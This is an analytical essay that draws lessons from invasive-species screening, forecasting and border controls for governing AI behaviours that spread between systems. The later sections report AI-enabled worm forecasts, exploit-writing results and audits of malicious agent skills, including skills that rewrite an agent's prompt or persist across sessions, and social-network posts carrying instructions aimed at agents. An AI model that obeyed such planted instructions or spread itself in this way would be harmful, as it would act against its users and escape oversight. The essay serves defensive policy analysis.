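Screening matters only if someone has to act on the results. US senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This resembles Australia's permitted list. A developer would have to wait while an unclear case was reviewed, so uncertainty would mainly burden the developer and its customers. The act was not law in early December 2026.

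A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October, would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A tendency to spread with unknown effects would rarely meet that standard. A court order might come as late as the US ban on Burmese pythons did, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

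Anthropic's June proposal listed broader options, under which an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency would still have to go to court but would not have to show that the danger was imminent. This approach works better when effects are unknown, because a missing test could itself be grounds for action.

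As Anthropic noted in February, California and the EU already require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. But developers don't need a regulator's approval before each release. Live in the Future proposes that they also be required to publish independently verified replication tests for every large model. This requirement would not stop a release, but it would start to build the record needed for screening.

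These laws and proposals mainly concern the developers of large models. Anthropic's proposal, for example, covers only companies with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on a model small enough for a single GPU, and OpenClaw's users set their own agents' permissions. Makers of agent software could apply a permitted list to those permissions, switching off risky ones until someone has a reason to turn them on. A mistaken restriction would also do less harm. Keeping a model off the market affects everyone who would have used it, while an agent that needs approval to install a skill can still do most of its work.

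## How are newcomers ranked before their harm has been measured?

Screening works when someone asks for permission to bring a species in, but stowaways arrive without anyone asking. An agency can't train inspectors and write removal plans for every species that might turn up. To choose which ones to prepare for, agencies can look at the harm each species has already done elsewhere, or ask experts to forecast which will arrive and cause harm.

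### Ranking by the worst recorded harm

In 2020 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), a scale for the harm that alien species do to native ones. *IUCN EICAT Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2020) defines the scale's five levels.

| Level | Worst effect on native species |
|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Researchers looked for harm to individual plants or animals and found none |
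| Minor | Individuals grow, survive or breed less well, but their numbers do not fall |
| Moderate | At least one native population shrinks |
| Major | A native species disappears locally, but could return by itself |
| Massive | A native species disappears locally and could not return by itself, or dies out worldwide |

The top three levels count as harmful. A native species "could return by itself" if it would probably come back within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, once the alien species was gone.

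Assessors look for evidence of harm through 12 mechanisms. Some are direct, such as competition, predation, grazing, disease and interbreeding. Others work through the habitat, such as when an alien plant changes how often the land burns. The worst harm recorded anywhere, through any mechanism, determines the species' level. In a made-up example from IUCN, a species has massive effects in Viet Nam, major ones in Fiji and moderate ones in France, so its global level is Massive. It stays Massive even if managers later bring the damage under control, because the species has already been shown to be capable of that much harm.

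A single study can decide the level if it measured the effect at a suitable scale, as IUCN (2020) explains in separate guidelines. A species can therefore rank higher just because more people have studied it. Suppose each study has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a massive effect. The chance that at least one of n independent studies does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one study and 64% for 20. A reviewer who took no part in the assessment checks each one, which should catch some of these errors.

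Assessors also state how confident they are. High confidence means roughly a 90% chance that the level is right, medium means 65% to 75%, and low means about 35%. Confidence falls if the study covered only small plots, if sources conflict, or if something else, such as pollution, could explain the decline. When the main cause is unclear, assessors attribute the decline to the alien species as a precaution.

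A species is classed as Data Deficient if there is too little evidence to choose a level. This category also covers species that arrived too recently for any effects to show. Because these species are kept separate from Minimal Concern, missing evidence doesn't count in their favour, whereas it can in the weed questionnaire. But a Data Deficient species has no position on the scale, so a manager who works down the list from Massive may never get to it.

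EICAT covers only harm that has already happened outside a species' native range. Assessors must not project a decline into the future or assume that an effect in one place will occur in another. IUCN therefore warns that EICAT "is not a risk assessment" and that agencies should not use it alone to set priorities.

### How much assessors disagree

Under the EICAT procedure, assessors try to reach a consensus and settle remaining disagreements by majority. The published level doesn't show how much they disagreed at first.

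In 2019 González-Moreno and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by having 89 specialists score 57 alien species using 11 impact questionnaires. On average, the standard deviation of a species' scores was 40% of their mean. If the mean score was 10, many assessors would have given the species less than 6 or more than 14. All 11 questionnaires produced considerably inconsistent scores, though scores were more consistent when a questionnaire had fewer scoring levels and when assessors knew the species well. The team recommended training assessors and making final decisions by consensus.

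### Forecasting Britain's next invaders

Agencies use "horizon scanning" to mean a search for harmful species that have not yet established in a country. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes a scan for Great Britain that relied heavily on consensus.

1. Twenty-eight experts formed five groups, for plants, vertebrates, marine species, and land and freshwater invertebrates. Together they considered 591 species.
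2. Each group scored its species from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of arriving within ten years, of establishing, and of harming native wildlife. They multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125.
3. They dropped every species that scored below 3 on any of the three, which left 245.
4. At a two-day workshop in April 2013, the experts defended their scores, questioned each other's and voted where necessary.

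The groups multiplied their scores, whereas the weed questionnaire adds up points, so a species that can't survive the climate won't rank high on its other traits alone. But the scores from 1 to 5 are not probabilities, and the experts treated the totals only as a starting point. For example, the Asian longhorn beetle and the pine processionary moth both scored 100, but the workshop put the beetle in the top ten and the moth in the next ten.

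The experts planned to rank every species by number, but soon agreed this was impossible. They put the quagga mussel first, with the full 125 points, and sorted the next 29 species into bands without ranking them within each band. They listed the rest, unranked, as medium risks. A later scan for the European Union, described in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, scored spread separately from establishment and cut 329 species to 66.

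### How many of the predicted species arrived

Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, checked the British list against records up to December 2022.

| Position on the 2013 list | Species | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 21 to 30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Medium risk | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| Total | 92 | 31 | 34% |

The list's order and its arrival scores both helped predict which species would arrive. Species in the top 20 arrived two and a half times as often as those in the medium group. Of the 46 species with the highest arrival score, 22 arrived, compared with nine of the other 46. About 78% of the listed land invertebrates arrived, but only 23% of the plants and 11% of the freshwater invertebrates.

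Species were more likely to arrive if they had reached Britain before without establishing a population, or if they already lived in many nearby countries. An agency could check both facts without a workshop, so it would be useful to know how much the experts' judgement added.

The overall rate of 34% is hard to judge by itself. The experts also considered about 500 species that they left off the list, and the list is only useful if a smaller share of those arrived. The rate also doesn't include harmful arrivals that nobody had considered. Successful border inspections can lower it, because a listed species that inspectors keep out counts as a wrong prediction.

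Arrival is also only the first of the three things the experts predicted. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* objects that finding a listed species does not show that anyone prevented its spread or harm. The yellow-legged hornet is better evidence that the scan helped. According to the *Horizon Scanning Brief Report* (2025), officials put it on an alert list after the 2013 forecast and asked the public to report sightings. People have seen the hornet in Britain every year since 2016, but rapid responses have kept it from becoming established. Officials might have prepared without the forecast, though, because the hornet was already spreading in France.

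*Trouble on the horizon* questions whether these exercises should be called horizon scanning, because most start from databases of species already known to be invasive elsewhere. A species with no record of invasion can't get onto such a list, however harmful it might turn out to be. The method is therefore weakest for unfamiliar organisms, and it would be weakest for new kinds of AI behaviour too.

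### What lags do to a ranking

Ten years is long enough to see whether a species arrives, but any harm it does often takes longer to appear. In 1995 the ecologist Ingo Kowarik measured the time between the first planting of 184 alien trees and shrubs in Brandenburg and their first spread into the wild. The delay averaged 147 years (131 for shrubs and 170 for trees). This average may be too low, because Kowarik could include only species that had already spread, not those that will spread later.

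A much larger study in 2024, by Robeck and colleagues, used dated herbarium specimens of 3,505 alien plant species in nine regions. It found a lag in 35% of more than 5,700 invasions, lasting 40 years on average and 320 at most. This average covers a different period from Kowarik's, which counted from when the plants were first grown in gardens, because Robeck and colleagues followed plants that were already growing wild.

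A simple model shows how often a check would come too early. If lags vary randomly around an average of L years, following an exponential distribution, the share of lagging species that have not yet started to spread after t years is

e^(−t/L)

If the delay before harm appears averages 40 years, 78% of harmful newcomers would still look harmless after ten years and 47% after 30. With Kowarik's average of 147 years, the figures would be 93% and 82%.

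A ranking by recorded harm places recent arrivals too low relative to species that arrived long ago. A low ranking should expire after some years unless someone rechecks it. Peyton and colleagues recommend repeating horizon scans regularly, and experts repeated the British scan in 2019.

Ecologists use the term invasion debt for future invasions that past introductions have already set in motion. In 2011 Essl and colleagues compared the number of alien species in 28 European countries with measures of each country's population, wealth and trade. Measures from 1900 explained the species counts better than measures from 2000, although most of the introductions had happened since 1950. If that pattern continues, the effects of recent trade will mostly appear later this century. Closing a pathway today would not stop invasions by plants that are already in people's gardens.

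AI developers may be building up a similar debt. People keep the open-weight models they have downloaded, and a model that can't spread by itself today might do so once someone gives it better tools. Nobody has measured how long such a lag would last.

### A forecast for AI-enabled worms

Most AI behaviours that spread have too short a history to be ranked by recorded harm, so researchers have to rely on forecasts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), produced for the research organisation GovAI, gives a detailed forecast. It covers worms that people create with AI's help and that wipe, lock or corrupt data on many computers.

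Their narrow scope excludes instructions passed between agents, traits in training data, any harm that isn't economic, and worms that can change their own code after release, as the one built by Guan and colleagues did.

The main precedents are two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry would have done more without an accidental off switch. Both worms used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked weeks earlier. Halstead and Righetti conclude that making such tools is the main obstacle for most attackers. They call a tool an "elite exploit" if it gives an attacker control of a computer over a network, needs no action by the user and works on more than ten million systems.

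The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that the class is capable of an attack in a given year by the chance that at least one member would be willing. The result is pᵢ, the chance of an attack from that class. The expected damage from the year's first major attack is then

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × D

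where D is the damage such an attack would do. If two classes had chances of 10% and 20% and the others had none, the chance of an attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss would be $2.8 billion a year.

This calculation treats the classes as independent, but WannaCry and NotPetya came from the same leak, and a powerful open-weight model would become available to every class at once. If attacks cluster, the formula overstates the chance of at least one in a given year. It also leaves out any attacks after the first in a year, because Halstead and Righetti could not predict whether a first attack would lead to better defences or to imitators.

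The number of attackers also matters a great deal. Survey respondents put the number of individual professional hackers at between 10,000 and 100,000. If a quarter of them could make an elite exploit, between 2,500 and 25,000 people would have one. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a destructive worm in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 22% with 2,500 people and 92% with 25,000. Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight that the model should perhaps have had a separate term for the number of attackers.

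### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters and four experts replied.

Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

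| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts: no AI progress | Experts: with the new ability | Superforecasters: no AI progress | Superforecasters: with the new ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The higher figures assume that AI has the ability, so they are not forecasts for 2026. The risk model gave a smaller increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, partly because it counts only the first attack.

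Halstead and Righetti do not believe the respondents' totals for a world without AI progress. Worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year since 2009, roughly a tenth of what respondents expected. The three- to fivefold increase may be more reliable than the totals, because someone who overestimates the totals with and without AI progress by the same factor still gets the ratio right.

The sample was small, and the team had recruited the experts because they were easy to reach. Some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the danger but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. They had no chance to discuss their answers.

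Discussion doesn't always remove such differences. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their answers still varied widely for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. These quantities also have the most influence on a forecast of total harm.

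Respondents also estimated when AI would gain the ability described in the scenario. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives medians of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. They write that these dates "now appear conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Claude Mythos, did so 181 times. No single attack that Anthropic reported fully met the definition of an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the threshold. The respondents' forecasts were out of date within months, whereas the British species list was still useful after ten years.

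### Leaving a gap or making an estimate

EICAT assessors label a species Data Deficient, without giving it a level, when there is too little evidence. Halstead and Righetti instead use judgement where evidence is missing, and give a wide range, often spanning a factor of ten to 100. Their method gives a company an estimate to weigh against the cost of safeguards, which a Data Deficient label can't provide. But people may remember the 41% and forget that it came from a handful of experts. It would help to publish both a rating of the recorded evidence and a separate forecast, along with the forecast's date and the number of people who made it.

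On a scale like EICAT, most of the AI behaviours in earlier experiments would not get a level. They would come under No Alien Population, a category that includes animals known only from captivity. IUCN accepts that a lack of evidence for a wild population has to count as evidence that there isn't one, since nobody can prove that none exists anywhere. That is reasonable for a raccoon, which people would notice, but much less safe for a trait hidden in a model's weights.

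## How well do border inspection and treatment stop stowaway organisms?

Rankings and forecasts prepare a country only for species that someone has listed, and many stowaways are unlisted. Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014), in *Pathway-level risk analysis*, studied wood-boring insects that travel in pallets and crates. Port inspectors in the United States and New Zealand had found 368 species of bark beetle and longhorned beetle. The study used an estimate that another 2,100 species in these two groups travel the same way, but too rarely for inspectors to have recorded them. Of the 21 species in these groups that established in the United States between 1909 and 2008, three had never appeared in the port records.

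Nobody could assess nearly 2,500 beetles individually, but a hot kiln kills most of them regardless of species. Leung and colleagues therefore argue that agencies must manage whole pathways to prevent accidental arrivals.

### Six categories of pathway

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, sorts pathways into six categories.

- Release in nature: people set a species free on purpose, for example to hunt it or to control a pest.
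- Escape from confinement: a species gets out of a garden, farm, zoo or aquarium.
- Transport as a contaminant: a species travels in or on the traded goods themselves, such as an insect on a nursery plant.
- Transport as a stowaway: a species travels in the ship, vehicle, luggage or packaging, such as a beetle in a crate of tiles.
- Corridor: a species moves along a route that people have built, such as a canal between two seas.
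- Unaided: a species spreads naturally from a country where people had already introduced it.

Border inspection and treatment deal mainly with contaminants and stowaways. Screening before import suits releases and many escapes, and a species that swims through a canal or flies across a border arrives without a shipment to inspect.

### How many units inspectors need to check

Suppose that a share p of the units in a large shipment is infested, and an inspector checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one infested unit is

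1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of the units in a shipment are infested, inspecting 600 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one infested unit. If 1% are infested, inspecting 20 gives only about an 18% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires inspecting about 3/p units, where p is the fraction infested. The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

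Checking a fixed percentage of every shipment therefore gives very uneven protection. A 2% sample is 20 plants from a shipment of 1,000, but 2,000 plants from a shipment of 100,000. If 1% of the plants are infested, an inspector would probably miss the pest in the small shipment and almost certainly find it in the large one.

The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that inspectors recognise every infested unit they look at. If they recognise only half, p is effectively halved, and the chance of detection with 600 units falls from 95% to 78%. Pests also tend to cluster, so a sample taken from the nearest boxes can miss an infestation further back. (The same arithmetic would apply to anyone sampling messages between AI agents.)

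Inspectors rarely have time for large samples. In fiscal year 2010, the United States had about 65 full-time inspectors for imported live plants, or one for every 43 million plants. Checking every plant would have required each inspector to look at about six a second throughout a 2,000-hour working year.

### What random audits find

Since 1997 the US Department of Agriculture has also run audits. Inspectors search a random sample of cargo more thoroughly than usual and record the clean shipments as well as the infested ones. *Arrival rate of nonindigenous insect species into the United States* (Work, McCullough and colleagues, 2005) used four years of these audits to estimate how many insect species were arriving.

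Their method infers the number of unseen species from the rare ones. If f₁ species turned up exactly once and f₂ turned up exactly twice, the number still unseen is roughly

f₁² / (2f₂)

If auditors saw 20 species once and five species twice, they would estimate that about 40 more remained unseen. The estimate is useful only if it stabilises as auditors inspect more cargo, which it began to do on two of the four pathways.

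| Pathway | Insect species found | Estimated species arriving | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refrigerated sea cargo | 46 | 163 to 237 | 19% to 28% |
| Cargo crossing from Mexico | 13 | 27 to 42 | roughly 30% to 50% |
| Refrigerated sea cargo | 49 | still rising | unknown |
| Air cargo | 19 | still rising | unknown |

In refrigerated sea cargo, auditors found a new species about once every 54 inspections, with no sign of running out.

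These percentages measure how completely the audits listed the arriving species, not how many insects they stopped. A species that auditors caught once counts as found, even if it also arrived in many containers that nobody opened. Routine inspections at the time covered at most 2% of cargo.

Work and colleagues also suggested that 42 insect species may have become established through the four pathways in those years, assuming that 2% of arriving species do. The figure of 42 is very uncertain because 34 of those species came from refrigerated cargo, where the estimate of arrivals had not stabilised.

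For live plants, the audits test routine inspection more directly. In the 2009 fiscal year, routine inspectors found pests in 810 of 24,781 shipments of 24 common types of plant, or 3.3%. In random audits of the same types, the same inspectors found pests in 118 of 996 shipments, or 11.9%. If the audits show the true rate of infestation, routine inspection caught about 28% of infested shipments. Allowing for chance in the audit sample, the share was probably between 24% and 33%. It may be lower, because auditors can also miss eggs and diseases that do not yet show symptoms.

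The inspectors found more than three times as many infested shipments when they searched more carefully, so they could evidently recognise the pests. The shipments they missed matter because almost 70% of the damaging forest insects and diseases that established in the United States between 1860 and 2006 probably arrived on live plants.

Australia and New Zealand check their inspection of air passengers and mail in a similar way. Officers search a random sample of people and parcels that have already passed inspection and count what the first check missed. If, for example, inspectors found forbidden goods on 3% of all passengers, and an audit found them on 1% of those let through, the inspectors would be catching about three-quarters of the passengers who carry such goods.

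### Why interception counts are misleading

An interception is the discovery of an unwanted organism at a border. Agencies often publish the number of interceptions, but this depends on several things at once:

interceptions = infested arrivals × share inspected × share that inspectors recognise

A rise in the number of pests caught at the border can mean that more pests are arriving or that inspectors are doing a better job. If the number of infested shipments halves while inspectors check twice as many shipments, the number of pests caught stays the same.

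The main US database of interceptions can't be used to calculate what share of shipments is infested, because it leaves out clean shipments. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) found 13,768 records in the database of insects in wood packaging between 1984 and 2008. Inspectors also choose what to search according to local priorities, and may stop at the first serious pest they find.

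Interceptions of longhorned beetles rose steeply from the mid-1990s, about when inspectors began paying more attention to wood packaging because the Asian longhorned beetle had turned up in New York. Recorded pests from Mexico also increased after the 1994 North American trade agreement brought more imports and inspectors began looking harder at Mexican wood. Neither increase shows that a typical pallet had become more likely to carry pests.

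### Heating and fumigating wood packaging

Larvae inside a plank are hard to see, so treating all the wood makes more sense than searching for larvae. In 2002 the members of the International Plant Protection Convention adopted ISPM 15, a standard for pallets, crates and loose timber used to brace cargo. Treatment companies either heat the wood until its core has stayed at 56 °C for 30 minutes or fumigate it, originally with methyl bromide, and then stamp it with an official mark. The United States phased in the standard between September 2005 and July 2006, and now sends back wood that doesn't comply, usually along with the goods shipped with it.

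Haack and colleagues compared random audits from before and after the change. They left out Canada, which was exempt, and China, whose packaging the United States had regulated since 1998. Across four comparisons, which varied the starting date and whether Mexico was included, the share of infested consignments fell by 36% to 52%, from about 0.2% to 0.1%. Only the largest fall was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level.

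The comparison rests on very few infested consignments. The 52% fall is based on nine that auditors found before the change and 15 that they found afterwards, among a much larger number of consignments. The team calculated that they had at best a 62% chance of detecting a true fall of one half. They had at least a 95% chance of detecting a fall of 90%, so the standard is unlikely to have had such a large effect over this period. The standard originally aimed to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of these pests.

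The true effect could be larger than the audits show. New Zealand, Australia and the European Union enforced the standard before the United States did, so some of the wood in the "before" group had probably been heat-treated already. The audits also counted a consignment as infested whether it held one larva or hundreds. On the other hand, the "after" group included only wood with the official stamp, and about 28% of consignments were still unstamped in late 2005, falling to about 2% by 2009.

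Haack and colleagues point out that the long-term fall would be about 97% if an early New Zealand survey was typical of the world. That survey found live insects in 4.3% of consignments between 1989 and 1991. But another New Zealand survey in 1993 found them in only 0.67%, although its inspectors only looked in from the container doors and didn't unload the goods. The long-term fall could therefore be much smaller than 97%.

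Live insects can turn up in stamped wood for several reasons. A kiln may have cold spots, beetles can infest the wood after treatment if bark remains, and some companies stamp wood they never treated. Some insects also survive treatment that meets the heat standard. The U.S. Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers* describes an experiment in which a few insects survived treatment at 56 °C, but none survived 30 minutes at 60 °C.

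A follow-up study, *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022), extended the audit record to 2020 and included China, with less encouraging results.

| Period | All wood packaging infested | General container packaging infested | Packaging from Mexico infested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004, before the standard | 0.34% | 0.40% | 0.29% |
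| 2005–2006, phasing in | 0.13% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 2007–2009 | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.08% |
| 2010–2020, with limits on bark | 0.22% | 0.37% | 0.04% |

The overall rate fell by 61% and then gradually rose, even though the standard had become stricter about bark. By the last period it was 36% below the starting level, which just missed significance at the 10% level. The rate for general packaging from sea containers did not fall significantly, while the rate for packaging from Mexico fell by 85%. The starting level is uncertain because it is based on 12 infested consignments, only four of them in the general survey. Still, the difference between Mexico and the rest suggests that the result depends heavily on how well each exporting country applies the treatment.

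Even a low rate of infestation lets in many insects when trade is large. Haack's team estimated in 2014 that, at an infestation rate of 0.1%, about 13,000 containers with live wood pests would enter the United States each year.

### Is a partly effective treatment worth the cost?

Leung and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of ISPM 15 for the United States up to 2050. Treatment cost about $1.50 per pallet, and they put the initial cost to the economy at $437 million. A new wood-boring pest causes an average of $34 million in damage a year, counting only losses to timber producers and homeowners. They assumed the damage begins ten years after the pest establishes.

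On those figures, the standard loses money at first. But exporters reuse pallets for about six years, so the cost drops after the first round of treatment, while each pest kept out saves money every year. In the model, the cumulative net benefit becomes positive in 2024 and reaches $11.9 billion by 2050, with 105 fewer pest species established.

This result assumes that the standard reduces arrivals by 52%, the highest of Haack's four estimates. The net gain from a smaller reduction can be estimated roughly from the model's worst outcomes, which are losses of about $4.8 billion. This is presumably the cost of treatment with almost no benefit, so the benefit at 52% would be about $16.7 billion. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the effect on arrivals, a 36% reduction would still leave a net gain of about $7 billion, and the standard would break even at a reduction of about 15%.

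Other assumptions matter more. When Leung and colleagues allowed for all their uncertainties together, only 53% of simulations showed a net benefit. The average gain was $9.2 billion, but the median was $0.5 billion, because a few very destructive pests account for much of the average. They therefore compare the standard to insurance.

The main model also assumes that pest arrivals grow in line with imports. In an alternative version, arrivals grow at a fixed rate based on past invasions, and the standard results in a loss of $1.2 billion. The economic case is therefore reasonable but far from certain, and it is weaker because general container packaging has not improved since 2014.

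### Flushing ballast tanks in the Great Lakes

Scientists blame ballast water from ocean-going ships for 65% of invasions in the Great Lakes–St Lawrence basin since the St Lawrence Seaway opened in 1959 (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022, *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*).

In 1989 Canada asked ships to replace foreign ballast with mid-ocean water before they entered the Great Lakes, and in 1993 the United States made this compulsory. New species kept appearing. The rule did not cover ships that declared no ballast, which made up most of the ocean-going traffic. Their tanks still held some water and mud. If a crew filled such a tank in one lake port and emptied it in another, any organisms left in it could escape with the water.

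Canada closed this gap in 2006, and the Seaway's operators adopted matching rules in 2008. Ships from overseas must now exchange or flush the water in all their tanks until it contains at least 30 parts of salt per thousand, close to the level in the open ocean. Flushing washes many organisms out, and the salt kills most of the freshwater species that remain.

*Evaluating Efficacy of an Environmental Policy to Prevent Biological Invasions* (Bailey, Deneau and colleagues, 2011) examined each link between the rule and its intended result. A model based on trials on four ships suggested that exchanging ballast water removes or kills about 99.99% of freshwater plankton animals. In samples from ships in ordinary service, "empty" tanks held significantly fewer animals than before the flushing rule. Full tanks showed no significant change in the typical number, although the highest counts were lower.

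Compliance rose quickly once Canadian and US inspectors began working together in 2005. The share of full tanks with enough salt went from 68% that year to 97% in 2007. The rule for full tanks did not change in that time, so Bailey and colleagues attribute the improvement to enforcement.

Inspectors had to check nearly every tank to get reliable results, because a ship that broke the rule usually had only one or two bad tanks. If one tank is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of tanks that inspectors check. On a ship with 21 tanks, they would need to check 20 to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one. If they checked only one or two, they would miss it at least 90% of the time.

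Invasions fell too. Ricciardi gives the counts in The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*.

| Period | Ballast rules | New species found in the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | Little or no regulation | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Partial regulation | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Mandatory flushing | 4 |

The last figure is 85% below the one before it. Some of this fall may be due to delayed detection, because a small animal can live in a lake for years before anyone notices it. Ballast controls also can't easily explain the whole fall. If ballast caused 65% of the invasions in 1994–2006, as it did over the longer period, stopping all ballast invasions would have cut the total only from 26 to about nine. Either ballast caused more than its usual share in those years, or other changes and chance also contributed to the fall.

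Ricciardi and MacIsaac accept that several factors could have contributed, but consider the flushing rule the main cause. The tank samples support this because they show fewer organisms arriving and do not depend on when someone discovers a new species in the lakes.

### Why the ballast rule seems to have worked better

The flushing rule and ISPM 15 both treat everything on a pathway, including species that nobody has identified. Their results are not directly comparable, because the data for the flushing rule count new species in the wild, while those for ISPM 15 count infested consignments. Even so, the Great Lakes evidence for the flushing rule is considerably stronger, and there are practical reasons why that rule might have been more effective.

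Ships from overseas can reach the Great Lakes only by the St Lawrence River, so inspectors can wait for them in one place. In 2006 and 2007 they examined ballast tanks on 87% of arriving ocean-going and coastal ships. Wood packaging enters the United States in millions of containers through hundreds of ports, but the audits cover only about 6,000 consignments a year. Most of the control has to happen in the exporting country, where the importing government has little say over how carefully companies run their kilns.

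Inspectors can also verify more easily that a ship has flushed its tanks than that someone has heat-treated a pallet. They measure the salt in the tank water directly, and if there is too little, they can forbid the ship to discharge it. The stamp on a pallet shows that someone claims to have treated it, but inspectors can't measure how hot the core became weeks earlier. The salt test can still miss an unflushed tank, because water from some coastal ports is as salty as the open ocean. Inspectors also can't use it on tanks with no water to test, which made up nearly 60% of the tanks they checked in 2005 and a third in 2007.

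Flushing ballast tanks with seawater suits the lakes unusually well because it kills freshwater species, which are the ones most likely to survive there. It would do less to protect a seaport, where organisms from the open ocean or another coast might survive. Freshwater animals are also unlikely to get back into a tank during the rest of the crossing, whereas beetles can reinfest a pallet in a timber yard.

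Neither approach works well for live plants, because heat or salt strong enough to kill the pests would often kill the plants too. Much depends on what growers do before export. ISPM 36, an international standard adopted in 2012, covers pest control at nurseries. Port inspectors may catch pests that the growers miss, but in the American audits this kind of inspection missed about 72% of infested shipments.

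## Which channels between AI systems could be inspected or treated?

Operators could treat everything that passes through some of the channels that carry AI behaviours, as exporters do with wood packaging. This works only if someone controls the channel and the treatment leaves the useful content intact.

| Channel | Who controls it | Measured contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Registries of skills and plug-ins, such as ClawHub | The registry's operator | 0.2% to 17% of skills malicious, depending on the study |
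| Package repositories, where programmers share code | The repository's operator | Unknown for AI behaviours |
| Social networks for agents, such as Moltbook | The site's owner | 2.6% to 10% of posts contain instructions aimed at agents |
| Shared memory and working files | Whoever runs the agents | Unknown |
| Model hubs, such as Hugging Face | The hub's operator, until someone downloads the model | Unknown for hidden traits |
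| Training data | The developer who trains on it | Unknown for hidden traits |

Researchers have mostly measured contamination in channels whose contents anyone can download. Agents' memories and working files are usually private, so outsiders can't sample them. Package repositories have a long record of ordinary malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 75% of malicious packages in PyPI, the main repository for Python code, reached users. That figure doesn't measure how common malicious packages were.

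### Malicious skills in ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, sometimes with scripts attached. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 skills in March 2026 and 68,096 in mid-July.

Some early audits found high rates of malicious skills. The company Bitdefender put the share at about 17% in the first weeks, according to the security research group Unit 42. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) covered all 2,857 skills then in the registry and found 341 malicious ones (12%). Two other audits found lower rates. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* confirmed 76 malicious skills out of 3,984, and *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 as likely malicious (1.9% each). In March, *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 230 of 37,858 (0.6%). *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that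 the registry's own automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious at the end of May (0.3%).

These figures don't show that publishers became more honest, because the registry removed many of the reported skills while thousands of new ones arrived, and each study defined "malicious" differently. One busy attacker can also change the rate. Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appears to be a single campaign. *MalSkills* recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 of them were distinct.

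Liu and colleagues found a lower rate in two other registries, where they confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%). They ran suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds and counted only those that misbehaved. When they rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed ones, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to appear, which suggests about 80 more. Another 93% contained triggers that had not fired in time, so the true number could be much higher.

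Most of these malicious skills are not self-propagating AI behaviours. About 90% of the skills that *MalSkills* confirmed as malicious steal data. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found mostly ordinary malware from a few large campaigns. A few came closer to changing the agent in a lasting way. One made every later session run the attacker's code, and two others rewrote the agent's prompt to describe it as an autonomous agent that "expands, adapts, and evolves". None of the studies measured how many skills make an agent pass them on.

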